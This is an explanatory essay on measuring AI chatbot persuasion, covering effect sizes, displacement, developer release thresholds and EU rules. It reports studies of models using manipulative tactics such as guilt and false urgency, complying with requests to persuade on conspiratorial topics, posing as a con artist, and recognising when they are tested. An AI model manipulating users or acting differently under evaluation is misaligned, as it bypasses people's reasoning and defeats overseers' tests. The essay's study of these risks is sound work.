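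Such a test appears to need far fewer participants for chatbots, because their effects are larger. The test might have to distinguish a second dose that adds as much as the first from one that adds only half as much. If one dose moves opinion by 2 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, these possibilities differ by 1 point, and an experiment needs about 9,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. If one dose moves opinion by 9.4 points, as in the UK study, they differ by 4.7 points, and about 440 people per group are enough.

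For now, exposure is the main limit on campaigns that have to recruit each listener, but it is a much weaker limit on whoever controls an assistant that people already consult. The risk that users notice the slant and leave would hold such a persuader back, but no survey experiment has measured that risk.

### Displacement and rival persuaders

The formula compares a conversation with no persuasion at all. When the conversation displaces another source of persuasion, as a chatbot may displace a search engine, only the difference counts. In the UK study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people by 9.0 pp and a static message by 6.1. If a share q of the people who talk to the bot would otherwise have read the message,

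net effect = 9.0 − 6.1 × q

If everyone would otherwise have read the message, the conversation adds only 9.0 − 6.1 = 2.9 pp, about a third of its measured effect. If the conversation displaces a message from the other side, the two effects add, and the net effect can be as large as 9.0 + 6.1 = 15.1 pp.

Campaign budgets create displacement too, because money spent on a chatbot can't also be spent on advertisements. On Chen and colleagues' original assumptions, $1 million persuades 10,000 people through advertisements or between 13,000 and 21,000 through chatbots, so a campaign that switched would gain 3,000 to 11,000 people. With a deflator of 14% for both, the same money persuades 1,400 people through advertisements or about 1,800 to 2,900 through chatbots, and the gain from switching falls to about 400 to 1,500 people.

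Opponents can buy chatbots too. If each side moves 4,000 people to its side, 8,000 people have changed their minds but the result of the vote is the same. In a close race, the outcome depends on differences in reach and persuasiveness between the rivals, which a survey experiment with one chatbot cannot measure.

A model that argues equally hard for both sides may still shift opinion more toward one of them. In the benchmark's November study, models moved opponents by 17 to 26 percentage points when arguing for the more liberal side of the two issues, and by 8 to 12 points when arguing for the more conservative side. Each chatbot had to argue against the participant's existing view, so the two groups were different people. Conservatives on Prolific may be easier to persuade than liberals there, or the liberal arguments on these two issues may be stronger.

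Attacks on a chatbot's credibility would also lower the total. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a warning about ChatGPT's bias reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. If every participant in the texting example saw such a warning, the campaign would move about 400 people instead of 560. If only a tenth of them saw it, the campaign would still move about 544.

Competition between rival persuaders can do damage even when their effects on the vote cancel out. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a pessimistic scenario in which each side looks for facts that suit its models, invents them when it can't find any, and then tries to take over the institutions that produce facts. Stafford adds that something like this already seems to happen without AI.

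## How developers and regulators use persuasion tests

AI companies run persuasion tests to help them decide whether to release a model, because they have to make that decision before anyone can observe the model's influence on the public. A worrying result might lead a company to delay the release, search harder for misuse, protect the model's files better against theft, or train the model to refuse certain requests.

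### Capability, tendency and harm

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tells it to persuade. What developers call its propensity is how often it tries to persuade or manipulate people without being asked. The harm it causes in use depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and how people respond.

A model might persuade half of a campaign's opponents when the campaign instructs it to, yet never take sides when a user asks about housing policy. Restricting campaigns' access to the model would reduce the risk of such persuasion, but changing how it answers ordinary questions would not. Another model might argue poorly but flatter users into keeping bad investments, a problem that a capability test would not detect.

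Most experiments with persuasive chatbots measure capability, because researchers give the model a side to argue. Akbulut and colleagues also tried to measure tendency. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. An AI judge checked replies for eight signs of it, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one sign in 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies on public policy when the researchers told the model to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Ordinary assistants have no hidden goal, so even the lower figure may overstate how often they would manipulate people.

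Influence did not reliably increase with more such replies. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with smaller changes in belief, perhaps because the model used them when people resisted.

Another kind of test checks whether a model complies when asked to persuade someone of something extreme. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but less often on clearly harmful ones. Later GPT and Claude models tried less often, while later Gemini models tried more often. These results measure a company's safeguards, not whether the arguments would have convinced anyone.

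Harm is the hardest of the three to test, because researchers can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues used small stand-ins for harm, such as participants putting bonus money into a made-up investment fund or giving it up for a trial of a made-up food supplement.

### Ratings, simulations and real listeners

The cheapest test with human participants asks them how persuasive a text seems. In 2024, for example, OpenAI had its o1 model reply to posts from the Reddit forum r/changemyview, and human graders compared its replies with replies by people. The graders judged the model's reply more persuasive roughly 80% to 90% of the time, but the test did not measure whether they changed their own minds.

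Such ratings are a poor guide to actual effects. In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which studies had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message that people rated higher was the more persuasive one in only 58% of pairs, when tossing a coin would get 50% right. If the differences in ratings and in effects follow bell curves, their correlation r is related to the share of correct picks by

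share correct = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

A share of 58% implies a correlation of about 0.25. Noise in the measured effects must explain some of the wrong picks, so the true correlation is probably higher. Even so, a developer would often choose the wrong message.

Professional experience hardly helps people predict which messages will persuade. Broockman and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues in survey experiments with about 67,000 people, then asked 1,524 political practitioners to predict which messages had persuaded the public. The practitioners did barely better than chance. Both studies show that measuring people's attitudes gives information that asking for their opinion of a message doesn't. But they judged the guesses mostly against survey outcomes, so they don't show that surveys predict influence outside surveys.

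AI persuasion studies measure more varied outcomes than their headline comparisons suggest. Of the 12 estimates that Hölbling and colleagues combined, two used ratings of how effective a message seemed, and only one measured behaviour, by recording whether people followed a persuader's advice in a quiz. The researchers warn that ratings may overstate persuasion.

With simulated listeners, a developer can run thousands of conversations overnight on every new version of a model. In another of OpenAI's tests, one model posed as a con artist and tried to get a second model to hand over money. Such a test can show which tactics a model uses, but it relies on the simulated victim reacting like a person. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the two groups of users behaved differently.

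Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which could make their behaviour in the test unrepresentative. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model of that name, released in autumn 2026, showed much more of this awareness than earlier models, but that it is unclear how much this affected the results.

Tests that record people's attitudes or behaviour avoid these problems, but their results still depend on the setting. In Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies, the model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. The control groups may explain part of this pattern. On health, the control group read cards that looked like reviews from other people and were unusually persuasive, so the AI could seem weaker there even if it influenced people just as much. Outcomes also differed significantly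 in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US, but in only 5 of 14 between the UK and the US. A developer that tests only British participants could badly misjudge the influence of a product it sells in India.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides the clearest link between a persuasion test and a release decision. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that additional severe harm can reasonably be expected.

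The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level. When a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards, and a documented argument that they are adequate, before the company releases it to the public. The company considers the risk acceptable if a model stays below the critical level.

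Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model that reaches this level, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 British participants recruited through Prolific. 421 participants talked with a model that had been instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques, while 189 read cards with common arguments. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it stayed well below the alert threshold.

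The study was too small to show that the newer model was no more persuasive than the older one. Even if 421 people had talked with each model, the difference would have had to be about 10 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming an outcome that happens around half the time. This matters because the company assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model it develops before the next round of testing will reach the critical level. To check that assumption, it needs to know how fast persuasiveness is growing.

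Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a largest odds ratio of 3.6 for a change of belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. The same ratio can correspond to very different numbers of people changing their beliefs.

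| Change their belief after reading cards | Change it after talking with the AI, at an odds ratio of 3.6 | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 15.9% | 10.9 |
| 20% | 47.4% | 27.4 |
| 50% | 78.3% | 28.3 |

The model card doesn't give a number for either the rate among people who read the cards or the alert threshold. Outsiders who have only the model card therefore can't tell how many people the model persuaded or how close it came to an alert.

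The cards also argue for one side, so the ratio measures the AI's advantage over a static argument. For GPT-4o in the UK study of 707 issues, that advantage was about a third of the conversation's total effect. A company can use the advantage to estimate what AI adds to existing propaganda, but estimating a chatbot's total influence requires the total effect.

Google DeepMind's test is reasonable evidence about what a malicious user could achieve in one conversation with a British adult who had agreed to take part. It can't show how many people such a user would reach, or how an ordinary Gemini conversation affects anyone. Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. This helps to assess the safeguards, but didn't measure how the replies would affect people. xAI also tests for this risk,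 and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation.

### Persuasion without a release threshold

OpenAI used to have a persuasion threshold. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it tracked persuasion as one of four risks, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The company rated each risk from low to critical and would not release a model that remained above medium after safeguards. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, just above the low range.

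OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI now tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits that criterion poorly, since opinions usually change gradually and can change back.

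The blogger thezvi criticized the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

A reasonable argument for OpenAI's approach is that investigators who find a real influence campaign learn who is running it and what it publishes, which they couldn't learn from a survey. But they can do this only after the model's release, and only for campaigns they detect. The company also can't learn from its rules against political campaigning whether its next model will be twice as persuasive.

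OpenAI has since updated its Model Spec and begun work on a new framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that work on the framework began after a model approached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, so persuasion was not the trigger. The latest Model Spec is built around five values, including honesty and support for human agency, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (thezvi). These values bear directly on manipulation, but a company can find out whether its model follows them only by testing the model's tendencies.

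Anthropic has also measured persuasion without setting a limit for it. In a 2024 study, it asked people how far they agreed with a claim before and after they read a short argument by a Claude model or a person. The strongest Claude model was about as persuasive as the human writers. The study tested attitude change, which is better evidence than a rating, but it covered only single texts and immediate answers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Anthropic later counted requests for voting recommendations in actual use, but neither that count nor the 2024 experiment measures how a recommendation from Claude affects the person who asked for it.

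The UK's AI Security Institute has no product to release and runs its experiments mainly to inform policy. Its researchers helped run the UK study of 707 issues, which provides strong evidence about the models and instructions that persuade best in a survey. Its comparison of chatbots with search engines is closer to everyday use, because participants were looking for information. The first study would be more useful to a minister worried about propaganda, and the second to one deciding whether to warn voters against chatbots. In both studies, however, the researchers recruited the participants and gave them a topic or a choice of topics.

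### What European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerable people, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that their experiments cannot reproduce such harm. A test can therefore support the claim that a system distorts people's decisions, but showing that this leads to significant harm requires other evidence.

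The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Developers who follow the code's safety and security chapter must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At least one developer uses the same four categories in its own safety framework, a version of which METR (2025) has posted.

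The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions persuasion over several turns of conversation, personalised targeting, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Current tests are narrower. Experiments on Prolific don't test effects on important decision-makers such as finance ministers, and studies of isolated individuals can't show what happens when a whole community receives the same argument.

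The code asks for evaluations with external validity, meaning that their results should be a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Developers must document how the test environment differs from the real one. They must also try to elicit as much capability from the model as a realistic attacker could, and give it the kind of tools it will have in its expected use.

These last two requirements call for different persuasion tests. A test that imitates an attacker should give the model a hidden goal and the best available strategy, while a test that imitates expected use should let people ask the ordinary product whatever they like. The first could show a 10-point shift and the second none, and both results could be right. The code does not set a point threshold for unacceptable manipulation, so each developer has to define and defend its own.

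### Whether a survey effect is a safe upper bound

A cautious regulator might accept an unrealistic test because it exaggerates a model's influence. Participants have to hold the conversation, nobody argues back, and researchers measure their opinions immediately afterwards. If a model can't change people's opinions under these conditions, it will hardly change them in ordinary life.

This argument is sound for a single conversation. The survey figure includes the effect on people who would normally decline to talk, whereas an offer in ordinary life moves only those who accept. As long as the conversation would not backfire among people who decline, the survey figure is at least as high as the average effect of the offer, even if those who accept are unusually easy to persuade. Those who accept may move further than the survey average, so the survey figure is not an upper bound on the effect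 for them.

Such a bound is most useful when it is low. A survey effect of half a point would rule out large shifts from one conversation, but an effect of 9.4 points rules out very little, because a far smaller shift would decide a close election. If regulators treated 9.4 points as the real effect, they might needlessly restrict useful systems, since talking people out of conspiracy theories takes much the same capability as persuading them to support a policy.

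Repeated use can break the bound even if each conversation is much weaker outside the survey. If a share r of the effect survives until the next conversation and the effects add up, which nobody has properly tested, the total eventually exceeds the survey effect of one conversation whenever the deflator d meets the condition

d > 1 − r

The deflator is the share of an experimental effect that remains in deployment. If people consult an assistant every week and 87% of the effect lasts from one week to the next (r = 0.87), a deflator above 13% is enough for the accumulated effect to eventually exceed the effect measured in a single-conversation experiment. The median expert in Chen and colleagues' survey put the deflator for an advertisement at 14%. A regulator therefore can't rely on the single-conversation figure for an assistant that people consult weekly.

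Users' trust in a chatbot could also raise the effect. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticise experiments for treating a chatbot as the same stimulus for everyone, when one user may see an expert and another a company's mouthpiece. They found transcripts from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's conspiracy study in which people dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. Someone who has relied on an assistant for two years may be less suspicious, though they may also have noticed more of its mistakes. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they have yet to study, and trust may matter most there.

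Hackenburg and colleagues showed in petition experiments that a chatbot can mobilise people without changing their opinions. An attitude test therefore provides no upper bound on a chatbot's effect on behaviour, and a company worried about a particular action has to measure that action.

The bound also depends on testing the model in its most persuasive form. In the UK study, the predicted effect of the best combinations of model, training and instructions was about 70% above the average. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company in 2025 for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. If that training makes a model more persuasive, testing only the original model underestimates the fine-tuned model's persuasiveness.

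Finally, an average can hide rare but serious harm. If none of 421 participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/421, or 0.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 10 million users, that would be about 71,000 people. Larger trials would reduce this uncertainty only for people like the participants. Researchers usually have ethical reasons to exclude the people most at risk, so evidence about that group has to come mainly from monitoring after release.
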